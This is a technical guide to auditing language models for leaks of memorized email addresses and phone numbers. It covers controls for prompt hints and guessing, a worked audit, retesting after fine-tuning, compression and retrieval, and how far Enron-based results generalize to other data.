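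Exact matching misses near copies. If a prompt contains the fax number 555-0142 and the model answers with the office number 555-0143, the tester's script will treat the answer as new, although the model had to change only one digit. Testers can detect both exact and near copies by replacing the details in the prompt with invented ones and running it again. If the model now answers with the invented details, or with slight variations on them, it was copying.

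### Guessed details

Most organizations build email addresses from names. Anyone who knows that Odile Farnborough's employer uses the format firstname.surname can work out her address, and so can a model that was never trained on it.

Huang and colleagues left out enron.com addresses for this reason, but the outside addresses they used were often predictable too. When prompted with the 200 tokens preceding each address, the largest GPT-Neo model recovered 285 addresses, of which only 42 did not follow a standard pattern. When the prompt included five addresses from the same domain, the model recovered 1,200, of which only 17 did not follow a standard pattern.

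*Sleeping Secrets* measured guessing directly by testing a copy of GPT-2 that had not trained on the 100 target addresses. It still got 13 right, because the researchers had derived each person's name from the address. Another version of the benchmark used invented people with random twelve-character strings as addresses, and a model that had not trained on those got none right.

Phone numbers can also be guessable. Suppose a company's numbers all share their first six digits, which leaves 10,000 possible endings, and 2,000 of these are in the ground truth. A model that has learned only the first six digits and picks the rest at random will produce a real number about one time in five.

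### Controlling for hints in the prompt

Xiaoyu Luo and colleagues built a test around this problem in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* Their rule is that recovering a detail is evidence of memorization only if the prompt gave little of it away. To measure how much a prompt gives away, they remove punctuation and capital letters from both the prompt *p* and the target *s*, find the longest run of characters that the two share, and divide its length by the length of the target:

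overlap(s, p) = length of longest shared run / length of s

For an email address, they calculate the overlap separately for the part before the @ sign and for the domain, ignoring endings such as ".com", then average the two results, weighting each part by its length. For a phone number, they compare only the digits.

For example, the prompt "The email of Odile Farnborough is" contains all 16 letters of "odilefarnborough" in the address odile.farnborough@example.com. The longest run it shares with the seven letters of "example" is the "le" in "Odile", so the overlap is (16 + 2) / 23, or 0.78. For her other address, odilef77@example.com, the prompt contains "odilef" but not the digits, so the overlap is (6 + 2) / 15, or 0.53.

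The tester then picks a threshold τ and calculates the hit rate only for targets below it:

hit rate(τ) = targets recovered with overlap below τ / all targets with overlap below τ

A threshold of 0.9 excludes only targets that appear almost in full in the prompt. Lowering it to 0.5 also excludes both of Odile's addresses.

Luo and colleagues applied this to three multilingual models with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters. All three had trained on mC4, a public collection of web text, so the team could look up what was in the training data. They took passages from mC4 in 32 languages, each containing one person's name, email address and phone number. They collected up to 2,000 passages per language and nearly 49,000 in all.

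When prompted with the preceding 100 tokens, the largest model recovered 527 email addresses (about 1.1%) and 118 phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it recovered and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Half of the recovered phone numbers were French, and many of the hits came from prompts that already contained a nearly identical number, such as a fax line one or two digits away. Among email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate was close to zero in every language.

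Name prompts gave even less. The largest model recovered 172 addresses across six wordings, 143 of them Gmail addresses, usually made from the owner's name. In every language, it recovered none of the targets with an overlap below 0.36, the average for these prompts. The only phone numbers the models recovered from these prompts were Russian, and the digits of each also appeared in the email address in the prompt.

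The most persuasive result comes from 16,826 further cases whose addresses were not in the training data. At each level of overlap, the largest model was right about as often on these as on addresses it had trained on, which suggests that training on an address helped little. Log-probabilities also rose with overlap whether or not the address was in the training data, so a high log-probability is weak evidence of memorization when the prompt resembles the answer. The paper concludes that what earlier studies reported as leakage was mostly models completing hints in the prompt.

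### How far that conclusion holds

The case is strong for these three models, but "near zero" still includes some recovered details. When prompted with the preceding text, the largest model recovered an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20, a Swedish one with 0.33, and a Belarusian email address with 0.00. The last score may reflect the measure more than the model, because the formula compares characters. A name in Cyrillic letters scores zero against the same name in Latin letters, even though the Cyrillic version reveals the Latin one.

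The measure can also wrongly exclude addresses that are hard to guess. A threshold of 0.5 excludes odilef77 as too easy, even though nobody could guess the 77 from Odile's name. The model may have memorized some of the excluded addresses even if its hit rate on the remaining targets is low.

The evidence is weaker for the Enron emails. Luo and colleagues repeated earlier tests on GPT-J and recovered 333 Enron addresses by prompting it with the text that preceded them. The average overlap was 0.77 for the addresses they recovered and 0.55 for those they didn't, a much smaller gap than in their own models. They did not report a comparison with unseen addresses for GPT-J.

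Huang and colleagues made such a comparison for GPT-Neo in 2022. Their best name prompt, which imitated a forwarded message, recovered 40 of 3,238 addresses, or 1.24%. On the same number of addresses that were not in the training text, it recovered 0.19%, or about six. Only four of the 40 departed from a standard pattern. A tester who discards everything guessable would report four memorized addresses, while one who subtracts the guessing rate would report about 34. Because a model may have memorized an address that it could also have guessed, the second figure is probably closer to the truth, provided the two sets of addresses were equally easy to guess.

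The models Luo and colleagues tested were also old and small. The largest had 13 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*. DeepSeek-V3.1's 31 hits came from a list of 200 addresses that followed none of six common patterns, such as initial plus surname. The model could have guessed some of them using other patterns, such as surname before first name, but it is unlikely to have guessed all 31.

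The same study includes a second argument against Luo and colleagues. Its researchers asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to list Enron addresses, and 82% of those it gave were real, compared with 1.7% of GPT-Neo's address-like strings. They argued that the prompt could not have hinted at any particular address because it named nobody. This is only partly convincing, because a model could take the names of well-known Enron executives from news reports and add the company's usual address pattern. The team filtered guessable addresses out of its 200 targets but not out of these lists.

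A correct guess can also do harm. If a model gives a stalker Odile's email address, it makes no difference to her whether the model memorized the address or worked it out. Makhlouf and colleagues therefore count correctly guessed addresses as leaks. But Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the address pattern can guess without a model's help. How much the model adds depends on what the attacker already knew. It adds a good deal if the stalker knew only Odile's name and the model also supplied her employer's domain.

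Memorized and guessed addresses call for different remedies. Deleting Odile's emails from the training data and training again should stop the model from reproducing odilef77@example.com, but it won't stop the model from guessing odile.farnborough@example.com. Luo and colleagues raise a similar concern about editing a model to make it forget leaked details, because researchers who do this often choose the details without checking that the model had memorized them.

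### Decoys and other ways to measure guessing

A tester can use decoys to find out how often a model gets an address right by guessing. The tester makes up some people and their addresses, checks that the addresses don't occur in the training data, prompts for them in the same way as for the real ones, and counts any that the model produces as guesses.

The models in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* recovered none of 100 decoys, but this doesn't prove that the guessing rate was zero. If a model guesses each decoy correctly with probability p, it misses all 100 with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

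p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

so the 95% upper bound on the guessing rate is about 3%. With n decoys and no hits, the bound is roughly 3/n. On a list of 200 targets, a rate of 3% would produce about six hits by guessing. DeepSeek-V3.1's 31 are well above that, but the decoys can't show that the single hit from Qwen3-8B was more than luck. Decoys cost almost nothing to make, so a tester may as well use 300, which lowers the bound to 1%, or 3,000, which lowers it to 0.1%.

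The bound applies only to targets that are as easy to guess as the decoys. The decoys in this study were two or three letters of a name followed by a two-digit number, like odf42@enron.com. No model is likely to guess such an address, so zero hits was almost certain. The real targets may have included easier ones, such as a nickname plus a surname. In this study, the removal of patterned addresses is better evidence against guessing than the decoys are. Good decoys use the same formats as the real targets in the same proportions, including nicknames, middle initials and numbers.

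The alternative is to use real addresses that the model hasn't trained on, or to test the same addresses on a model that hasn't seen them. Three comparisons from two studies show how much the guessing rate depends on the test.

| Test | Recovered after training on the addresses | Recovered without training on them |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: GPT-Neo, name in a forwarded-message line | 1.24% | 0.19% |
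| *Sleeping Secrets*: GPT-2, random strings as addresses | 1% | 0% |
| *Sleeping Secrets*: GPT-2, names derived from the addresses | 42% | 13% |

Guessing alone would produce nearly a third of the 42%, the figure that looks by far the most alarming. In both *Sleeping Secrets* tests, the model was trained on unrelated text after it had learned the addresses. Before that later training, it recovered 95% of the random strings. The comparison text must be text the model has never seen, or the tester will mistake memory for guesswork and subtract too much. For this reason, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* removed news digests from its comparison emails.

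### A worked audit

Suppose a valve maker has fine-tuned a model on its correspondence and asks a tester whether the model leaks customers' email addresses. The tester has the correspondence and lists every address in it as the ground truth. She then asks the model for the addresses of 460 customers by name, several times each. Every prompt includes three other people's addresses from the correspondence as examples. The outputs contain 1,000 different strings formatted as email addresses.

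She puts the strings and the list into the same format and compares them. Sixty match, and the other 940 are either invented or real addresses from somewhere else. She doesn't write to any of them to find out which.

Next she checks the 60 against the prompts. She removes 20 that appeared only in answers to prompts that already contained them, which leaves 40 verified leaks. She does this before looking for guesses because some of the copied addresses are also guessable, and a copied address is not evidence about whether the model leaks data.

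A script then applies common address patterns to each owner's name. It produces 25 of the 40 addresses. The other 15, such as odilef77@example.com, contain parts that nobody could work out from the name.

The tester uses the last two checks to estimate how many of the leaks were guesses. Of the 460 customers, 60 have addresses that follow a pattern, and all 25 guessable leaks belong to them. She prompts the model for 60 made-up customers with the same kind of address, and it gets 23 right, so guessing can explain nearly all of the 25. The other 400 customers have unusual addresses. She prompts for 300 made-up customers with addresses in similar formats, and the model gets none right. The guessing rate for such addresses is therefore probably below 1%, which would account for at most about four of the 15 leaks in this group. At least 11 probably came from memory.

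| Count | What it includes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Everything in the form of an address | How many strings did the tester have to check? |
| 60 | Matches with the ground truth | How many real addresses are in the output files, which now need protection? |
| 40 | Matches that the prompt did not supply | How many people's addresses did the model give out? |
| 15 | Matches that were also hard to guess | How many leaks are good evidence of memorization? |

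In a one-sentence summary, the tester can write that the model disclosed 40 real addresses, 15 of which it is unlikely to have guessed. The company's lawyers will need the total because each of those 40 customers has had an address disclosed. Removing records from the training data can prevent the 15 leaks but would do little about the other 25, so the engineers will need the smaller figure.

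## Testing again after further training and in the deployed system

The valve maker's count of 40 leaks applies only to the model as it was on the day of the test, with the prompts and settings used. Companies usually go on to fine-tune a model on new text, delete records on request, compress the model to run on cheaper machines, or connect it to a chat window or a search system. Any of these changes can raise or lower the number of leaks, even if nobody adds a new address.

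The number can rise because a test counts only what the model outputs. If the model memorized Odile's address but gave another answer or declined to reply, the address is still in the model, and a later change may cause the model to output it.

### Training on other people's details

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) followed individual addresses through training. They inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia passages, each address exactly once. After checking that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced none of the addresses, they fine-tuned it on these passages. They saved copies of the model at regular intervals and prompted each copy with 25,000 short pieces of web text. They ran the experiment five times.

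Many addresses leaked soon after the model had trained on them. Others leaked only from a later copy of the model, after it had trained on other text. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization. It made up as much as a third of the memorization they found, and late in training it was about three times as common as the immediate kind.

The later text usually shared a name with the address. If a model trains on odile.farnborough@example.com early and on several other Odiles later, the later Odiles can cause it to leak the first one's address. To test this, the researchers took 177 addresses that had started leaking late, removed the text with matching names from the stretch of training just before each leak, and trained again. All but 10 stopped leaking. In a smaller test of four addresses, they replaced the later text with a new sample from the same dataset, and the addresses leaked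 in 10 of 28 trials. This suggests that the addresses would not inevitably have leaked, and that leaking did not depend on any single passage.

Earlier copies of the model may already have been able to produce some of the 177 addresses, because the researchers tracked them only with greedy decoding. In a separate comparison, top-40 sampling extracted up to 800 times as many addresses from the same prompts. Training on many people named Odile may also have made the model better at guessing an Odile's address. Even so, anyone who had tested only an early copy with greedy decoding would have missed addresses that the finished model gave out.

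Adding people to the training data also usually increased leaks of the addresses already in it. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten versions of GPT-2 XL on growing shares of the same list of addresses, from 10% to 100%. With top-40 sampling, they extracted 57 addresses from the version trained on half the list and 283 from the version trained on all of it. In 41 of 45 comparisons between two versions, the one trained on more of the list leaked more of the addresses they had in common, up to about 7.5 times as many.

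Removing some people's addresses from the training data exposed other people's. To imitate a company that honours deletion requests, the researchers extracted what addresses they could, deleted them from the data, fine-tuned the original model again on the rest and repeated the same prompts. The deleted addresses no longer leaked, but different ones did, and it took four rounds before the prompts produced nothing new. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Because two training runs on identical data can produce different models, the researchers also trained five models on the complete data for comparison. The models trained with some records removed revealed more new addresses in every case.

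The original model had given these newly exposed addresses unusually high probabilities, so they were probably close to leaking from the start. If Dermot asks the valve maker to delete his records and it then retrains its model, the company needs to test again for Odile's address as well as his.

### Training on harmless facts

The training text in those experiments was full of email addresses. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* tested whether training without any addresses could have a similar effect. The researchers trained three models to answer 1,052 factual questions with answers from Wikipedia. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each question several times and the training software makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. They then asked for the same 200 Enron addresses as before, using five wordings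 and ten attempts at each, and separately asked the models to list any Enron addresses they had memorized.

| Model | Targets recovered, before and after | Real addresses listed in free recall, before and after | Refusal rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 → 10 | 0 → 16 | 86.3% → 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 → 27 | 5 → 65 | 12.9% → 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 → 74 | 50 → 83 | 8.8% → 8.8% |

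DeepSeek-V3.1 recovered 37% of the targets after the further training, up from 15.5%. The training questions and answers contained no email addresses, so the model must have recalled the additional ones from earlier training or guessed them. It probably didn't guess most of them, because the researchers had excluded addresses with common patterns. The models still recovered none of the decoys, and the share of real addresses in DeepSeek's lists hardly changed (82.0% before, 82.2% after).

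Fewer refusals can't explain the rise either. DeepSeek refused exactly as often as before. Qwen3-8B answered about 19% of the prompts, up from 14%, far too small an increase to explain ten times as many addresses.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. For each model, Zhang and Mireshghallah reported the saved copy with the best result, and a company that stopped training at some other point might see a smaller rise. They also didn't try the same kind of training on another subject, such as mathematics, so it is unclear how much the factual questions contributed to the rise. The training task's resemblance to the test may matter. They describe the questions as free of PII, but their example asks for a named person's date of birth, and a model that has practised finding obscure facts about named people may get better at finding their email addresses.

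A company that checked only the model's general ability and refusals before release would probably have missed the change. Qwen3-8B's score on 60 general-knowledge questions showed no lasting decline, although a test that small would not reveal a modest loss.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at judging when to share details from its prompt, such as a user's emails or medical notes. This failure differs from leaking memorized text, but ordinary checks miss both. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small OpenAI models on emotional conversations or customer-support exchanges with no malicious content. The models' accuracy at deciding when to share information fell by 17 to 24%, while their safety scores changed by at most 2% and their general knowledge stayed level or improved. Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems lowered the privacy score by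 only 1.7%, so the effect depended on the content of the training data.

### Seen and unseen records

If further training brings out stored addresses, it should help only a model that has stored them. *Sleeping Secrets* tested this on GPT-2 Medium, trained first on 3,000 pairs of names and Enron addresses and then on unrelated Wikipedia text. The model could still give 42 of 100 target addresses. Further training, for which the researchers supplied no genuine private records, raised this to 63. They made the same changes to a matched model that had never trained on the 100 targets, and it guessed 13% of them both before and after.

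This is good evidence that the gain depended on earlier exposure. However, the researchers worked out the changes on the first model and copied them to the second, where they may have fitted less well. Training the second model separately would have been a stricter control.

The main experiment produced gains of 6 to 21 percentage points across six models with up to 4 billion parameters. Its new training text could have included some of the target addresses by chance, so the researchers repeated the experiment with text about other people and checked that it contained none of them. GPT-2 Medium still improved from 42% to 57.3%, and GPT-2 Large from 55% to 69%.

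The effect has clear limits, though. The names in this benchmark strongly hint at the addresses. When the researchers paired invented people with random strings instead, recovery stayed at 1% (an earlier version of the method raised it to 2%). With real addresses from outside enron.com, the earlier version raised recovery only from 46% to 46.7%.

Further training also did not undo unlearning, a kind of training meant to suppress chosen records. A model that had undergone moderate unlearning went from 71% to 71.3%, and one that had undergone stronger unlearning stayed at 32%. The researchers tried only one unlearning method on one model design. A company should still test after any such fix, because *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared four ways to reduce memorization and concluded that even the effective ones left ample room for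 improvement.

The failure with random strings is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's result, since DeepSeek gained addresses that followed no common pattern. Size may partly explain the difference, since DeepSeek-V3.1 has nearly two thousand times as many parameters as GPT-2 Medium. Its training data may also have included many copies of the same Enron addresses from the web. Neither study tested these explanations. For now, a tester shouldn't assume that further training will bring back every forgotten record, or that only guessable ones are at risk.

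### Compressing the model

Companies often quantize a model before releasing it, storing each of its weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. This rounding changes the weights slightly. A single wrong token makes an email address wrong, so rounding tends to damage recall of memorized strings more than general ability. How many of these strings the model can still reproduce depends on the model and the rounding method.

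Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal*, fine-tuned five models on 3,000 Enron emails mixed with canaries, which were invented business messages containing random reference numbers. They prompted each model with the opening of each message and compared two popular 4-bit formats, AWQ, which uses a sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and Q4_K_M, which does not.

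| Version | Canaries recovered from Llama 3.2 1B | Canaries recovered from Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 26.6% | 30% |
| 4-bit, Q4_K_M | 4.0% | 24% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 0% | 6% |

The figures for the larger model come from a single training run, but the gap between the formats is wide. The researchers recovered exactly the same canaries from an 8-bit version of the smaller model as from the uncompressed one. When they used a form of fine-tuning that changed the models less, both 4-bit formats reduced recovery to zero.

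*Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) tested compressed Pythia models on passages that the uncompressed models were known to reproduce. The 4-bit version of the 1-billion-parameter model still reproduced 72% of its passages and lost only about 4% of its general ability. The models with 410 million and 160 million parameters still reproduced 27% and 39%, respectively. The largest model reproduced the largest share, but three small models are weak evidence of what happens in a model hundreds of times larger.

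Compression is therefore no substitute for removing records. It can even restore knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, according to earlier research cited by Sasi. A company should test the exact file it intends to ship, and also the uncompressed model if it publishes that too.

### Retrieval and conversation history

Most extraction tests run a model by itself, with one prompt at a time. Customers are more likely to use a chat assistant that remembers the conversation and may have retrieval. In *The Good and The Bad*, adding retrieval reduced the number of email addresses extracted from the 245 reported in the baseline test to 2, but that study also used single prompts.

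Khaderi and colleagues checked whether the protection lasts through a ten-turn conversation. They opened each conversation with the first twelve words of a real Enron message and followed it with nine stock phrases, such as "Please call me at". In some conversations, the software added two Wikipedia passages at every turn. The model received either all the text so far or only the current turn. They ran 200 conversations for each combination of these settings and repeated the whole set three times. They did not count details already in the model's input, which made up 29 to 53% of the matches in the main experiment.

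The table gives the average number of real contact details that a model disclosed per conversation.

| Model | No retrieval, history cleared | No retrieval, history kept | Retrieval, history cleared | Retrieval, history kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.68 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| Pythia 12B | 1.87 | 1.57 | 0.33 | 1.16 |

Retrieval reduced leakage by 74 to 83% when the software cleared the history, but by only 26 to 38% when it kept the history.

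To find out why retrieval helps, the researchers replaced the fetched passages with random ones of equal length. Random passages achieved 91 to 99.5% of the same reduction when the history was cleared and 47 to 78% when it was kept, though the results with the history kept were too noisy to separate the two effects. Most of the benefit seems to come from putting a block of unrelated text in front of the model, which makes an email-like continuation less probable, rather than from finding a useful document. A company that retrieves from its own correspondence instead of Wikipedia can't expect the same protection, because the added text would resemble the emails and may itself contain personal details.

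With retrieval on, keeping the history multiplied leakage by 3.6 to 4.9, probably because the history keeps email-like text in the prompt. Without the history, the prompt contains two encyclopedia passages and a phrase such as "Please call me at", with little to suggest Enron. The history adds the Enron opening and the model's earlier replies, which often read like office mail. Keeping only the previous turn produced 104 to 125% of the leakage seen with full history. That fits this explanation, since each reply can carry the style of the emails into the next turn, but the study did not test the mechanism separately.

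Two other explanations account for less of the increase. A longer history gives the model more names from which to guess addresses, but the factor was still 3.6 to 4.4 after the researchers removed every address that the model could have built from visible words. Keeping the history also made the Pythia models' later output less predictable, so a general decline in their writing may have contributed. But GPT-J had the largest increase in leakage and showed no clear sign of such a decline.

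Without retrieval, history had no consistent effect. It raised GPT-J's leakage by a factor of 1.8, made almost no difference to Pythia 6.9B's and lowered Pythia 12B's by 16%. That drop is partly due to the counting rule, which excludes addresses in the opening message while that message remains in the input. When the researchers counted those addresses, Pythia 12B leaked slightly more with the history than without it.

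Clearing the conversation history after every turn cut leakage by 72 to 79% with retrieval on, but it would also leave the assistant unable to answer follow-up questions. The three models had not been trained as chat assistants, so a commercial product might leak much more or much less. Testers of such a product need to run whole conversations with its real history and retrieval settings.

### When to test again

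A full audit after every small edit would be expensive. The table lists the changes that justify at least a partial one.

| Change | What to test | Control to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on any text, even without personal data | Records from all earlier stages of training, by name prompt and free recall | The model before the change, and decoys |
| Adding or deleting records and retraining | Everyone still in the data, and anyone deleted | A model retrained on the unchanged data |
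| Unlearning or another privacy fix | The suppressed records and a sample of others | The model before the fix |
| Compression | The exact file that will ship | The uncompressed model |
| Turning on retrieval or changing its documents | Whole conversations | Random passages of equal length, and a search of the documents for the targets |
| Keeping more or less of the conversation | Whole conversations at the new setting | The same conversations with the history cleared |
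| New sampling settings | Repeated attempts at the new settings | The same model at the old settings |

Changes can also interact, for example when a model is compressed after unlearning, so the last test before release should cover the finished product. If another company hosts the model, the tester should record the model's version and test again when the provider replaces it.

The tester should keep a copy of the old model so that she can run both versions under identical conditions. She should also compare results person by person, because the total can stay the same even when different people's data leaks.

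Suppose the valve maker fine-tunes its model on product manuals that contain no customer details. The tester repeats her audit of 460 customers and finds 52 verified leaks, up from 40. Of these, 34 customers' addresses leaked both times and 18 are new, while 6 that leaked before no longer do. If the manuals had made no difference, each of the 24 customers whose result changed would have been equally likely to change in either direction. The chance of at least 18 new leaks among the 24 would then be

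P = [C(24, 18) + C(24, 19) + … + C(24, 24)] / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.011

where C(24, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* customers from 24. At about 1%, chance is a poor explanation, so the new model probably does leak more. The tester prompts again for her made-up customers too, in case the model has only become better at guessing. Whatever the cause, the company now has 18 customers whose addresses the old model had not given out in the audit, and it would need to know about them even if the total had stayed at 40.

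Retesting means keeping the list of real addresses for longer, so the tester should base the list's deletion date on when the company expects to retire the model.

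## What a result says about other people's data

The valve maker's tester could check the model against the company's own correspondence, but most people who want to know whether a model will leak their records have only a published score from a test on the Enron emails. To use that score, they have to assume that the model is about as likely to leak their records as Enron's.

### The case for Enron as a stand-in

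*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025), a study of compressed models, calls the Enron corpus "a realistic proxy" for the privacy risks of deployed systems. Companies now connect models to email archives, chat logs and private documents, and the Enron mailboxes look much like these sources.

The Enron emails resemble other people's email because they were written to get work done. Staff misspelled names, used nicknames, quoted each other at length and repeated the same signature in message after message. The emails also reflect real links between people, so an address appears next to colleagues' names and again in other people's replies. These patterns affect what a model memorizes and what it can guess.

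But the test may not match how a company uses its archive. If the company connects the archive through retrieval, the software puts emails into the prompt and the model never trains on them. Asante and colleagues measured memory of training data by giving Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 the 50, 100 or 200 tokens before an Enron address and counting how often the model completed it. In a separate test, they put personal details into the conversation and then asked for them back. Compressing the models left the training data as well protected as before but made the models worse at keeping details from the conversation private. Someone who looked only at the Enron score would have missed the risk that matters most to a company using retrieval. Enron results are better evidence for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own mail.

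### One company's mail

The Enron mailboxes belonged to about 150 people at one American company around the year 2000, and the phone numbers in them cluster around Houston. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, counted 135,307 numbers with Houston's area code, 713, compared with 10,739 with New York's 212 and one with Allentown's 484. A model that starts every phone number with 713 gets three of the ten digits right for by far the largest group. Guessing 713 would help much less with the phone numbers of a national retailer's customers.

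Lukas and colleagues ran the same tests on European court cases, the Enron emails and health-related Yelp reviews. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large, which they fine-tuned separately on each collection.

| Measure | Court cases | Enron emails | Health reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the collection's personal details that the model produced | 22.96% | 7.23% | 13.63% |
| Share of the details it produced that were real | 29.56% | 35.36% | 14.28% |
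| Names restored in redacted passages | 18.27% | 12.68% | 1.69% |
| Right name picked from 100 candidates | 70.11% | 50.50% | 28.31% |

Someone with only the Enron column would have underestimated extraction from the court cases by a factor of three and overestimated how often names could be restored in the health reviews by a factor of seven. Lukas and colleagues suggest that court cases and emails leak more because they repeat details in similar sentences. That explanation fits the last row but not the first, where the health reviews leaked nearly twice as much as Enron.

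Even the ranking of two models can change with the data. GPT-2 Large restored more names than the bigger GPT-2 XL on the court cases (18.27% against 13.11%) but fewer on Enron (12.68% against 15.25%). Chance may account for part of these gaps, but a law firm that used the Enron scores to pick the safer model would have picked the one that leaked more on court cases.

### Which details the tests look for

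Most Enron tests look for email addresses, partly because a script can find them. *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) tested two automatic methods on web text. Both were at least 98% accurate on email addresses. Only one could look for names, and it was 52% accurate. Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues could not write a useful search pattern for names. A diagnosis or a family quarrel has no fixed format either. If Odile's manager writes "Odile is off on Thursday for her scan", a search for addresses or phone numbers would find nothing in the message.

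The same paper ranks personal information by risk. A detail is high risk if it identifies one person, and extreme risk if it also reveals something sensitive about that person. By that ranking, most Enron tests measure leaks of high-risk details but not extreme-risk ones.

It is hard to say whether a model would leak Odile's scan more or less readily than her address. A model has to reproduce an address exactly to leak it, while it can reveal a scan in many wordings. But scans are common, so a model could also mention one by luck. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text into which they had inserted biographies, some made up from templates. The models memorized occupations, email addresses and random identity codes to different degrees, and could retain one fact from a biography while missing another. Models trained on several paraphrases of each biography,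 instead of exact copies, could still supply the personal details. A test that searches for one fixed string could miss such a leak.

### Details that developers mask

Some developers now remove the details that these tests look for. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens. Its developer used software to replace email addresses and numbers such as phone numbers with placeholders in the text it collected in-house. The English web text and code came mainly from outside collections. *BluePrint* (2025), a dataset of social media posts for training models, masks email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and usernames. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) points out that Dolma, the training collection for the OLMo models, also went through a filter for personal details. The filter could not recognize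 American phone numbers written with the +1 country code, so some probably remain.

Replacing a phone number with a placeholder keeps the rest of the sentence usable for training. "Odile is off on Thursday for her scan, so call her on 555-0142" loses the phone number but keeps the scan. If a tester asks the finished model for phone numbers and gets none, the result shows that the masking worked, but not whether the model would reveal the scan.

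Lukas and colleagues found evidence that models retain the text around such gaps. When they removed personal details from the court cases before fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, the share of details it produced fell from 23% to zero. Membership inference could still identify which sentences the model had trained on, with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.96 before the removal and 0.5 for guessing.

Before choosing targets, a tester should check the developer's documentation for any mention of masking. If the developer masked addresses and phone numbers, the test has to cover details that were left in, such as names, dates and facts in ordinary sentences.

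### How repetition changes the result

Makhlouf and colleagues grouped the Enron details by how often each appeared in the Pile. In the table from *On the Privacy of LLMs*, a detail counts as recovered if any of the seven models produced it in any of the 63 runs.

| Times in the training data | Email addresses | Recovered | Rate | Phone numbers | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% | 564 | 8 | 1.4% |
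| 2 to 3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% | 8,566 | 135 | 1.6% |
| 4 to 5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% | 4,323 | 64 | 1.5% |
| 6 to 13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% | 8,238 | 245 | 3.0% |
| 14 to 49 (phones: 14 to 45) | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% | 4,146 | 264 | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% | 1,425 | 375 | 26.3% |

The recovery rate for email addresses stayed below 1% up to 13 occurrences, then climbed steeply. The fifth of addresses that occurred at least 14 times accounted for 83% of those recovered. Phone numbers followed a similar pattern, though the most repeated fifth accounted for only 59% of those recovered.

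Suppose two firms each hold 10,000 customers' addresses. In the first firm's order records, every address occurs once. In the second firm's email archive, 9,500 addresses occur two or three times and 500 occur at least 50 times. At the rates in the table, the numbers recovered would be

first firm: 10,000 × 3/1,806 ≈ 17

second firm: 9,500 × 76/23,173 + 500 × 1,191/4,422 ≈ 31 + 135 = 166

The archives are the same size, but one leaks about ten times as much as the other. The overall Enron rate of 2.1% would have given an estimate of about 213 for each. (Rounding the rates to 0.3% and 26.9% before multiplying gives 163 for the second firm.)

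Neither firm should treat its figure as a forecast. The rates pool results from seven models and three kinds of prompt. All the runs together recovered 1,843 addresses, but the leakiest model averaged 413 per run with its most productive prompts, so a single test of one model would find far fewer. The first firm's figure is also based on only three recovered addresses out of 1,806. Its 95% interval is about 0.03% to 0.5%, or 3 to 49 addresses in 10,000.

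The effect of repetition also depends on how much other text the model trains on. For their Hubble models, Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into collections of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The models trained on the larger collection needed more repetitions to memorize them equally well. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them. An address that occurs 50 times in a firm's small fine-tuning set is therefore more likely to be memorized than one that occurs 50 times in the Pile.

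Fine-tuned models may not show the same pattern. In the models that Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned, a detail that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often, with no flat stretch at the start, and some details leaked after a single occurrence. Fine-tuning also changes the overall level of leakage. In Wang and Asokan's experiment, it raised one model's recovery of Enron addresses from 1.4% to 40.5%. The table gives a firm good reason to count how often each detail occurs in its own data before comparing itself with Enron.

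### Whom an average hides

At the second firm, the rate is about 27% for the 500 customers whose addresses recur and 0.3% for everyone else. The average is about 1.7%, but hardly any customer's address has that chance of being leaked.

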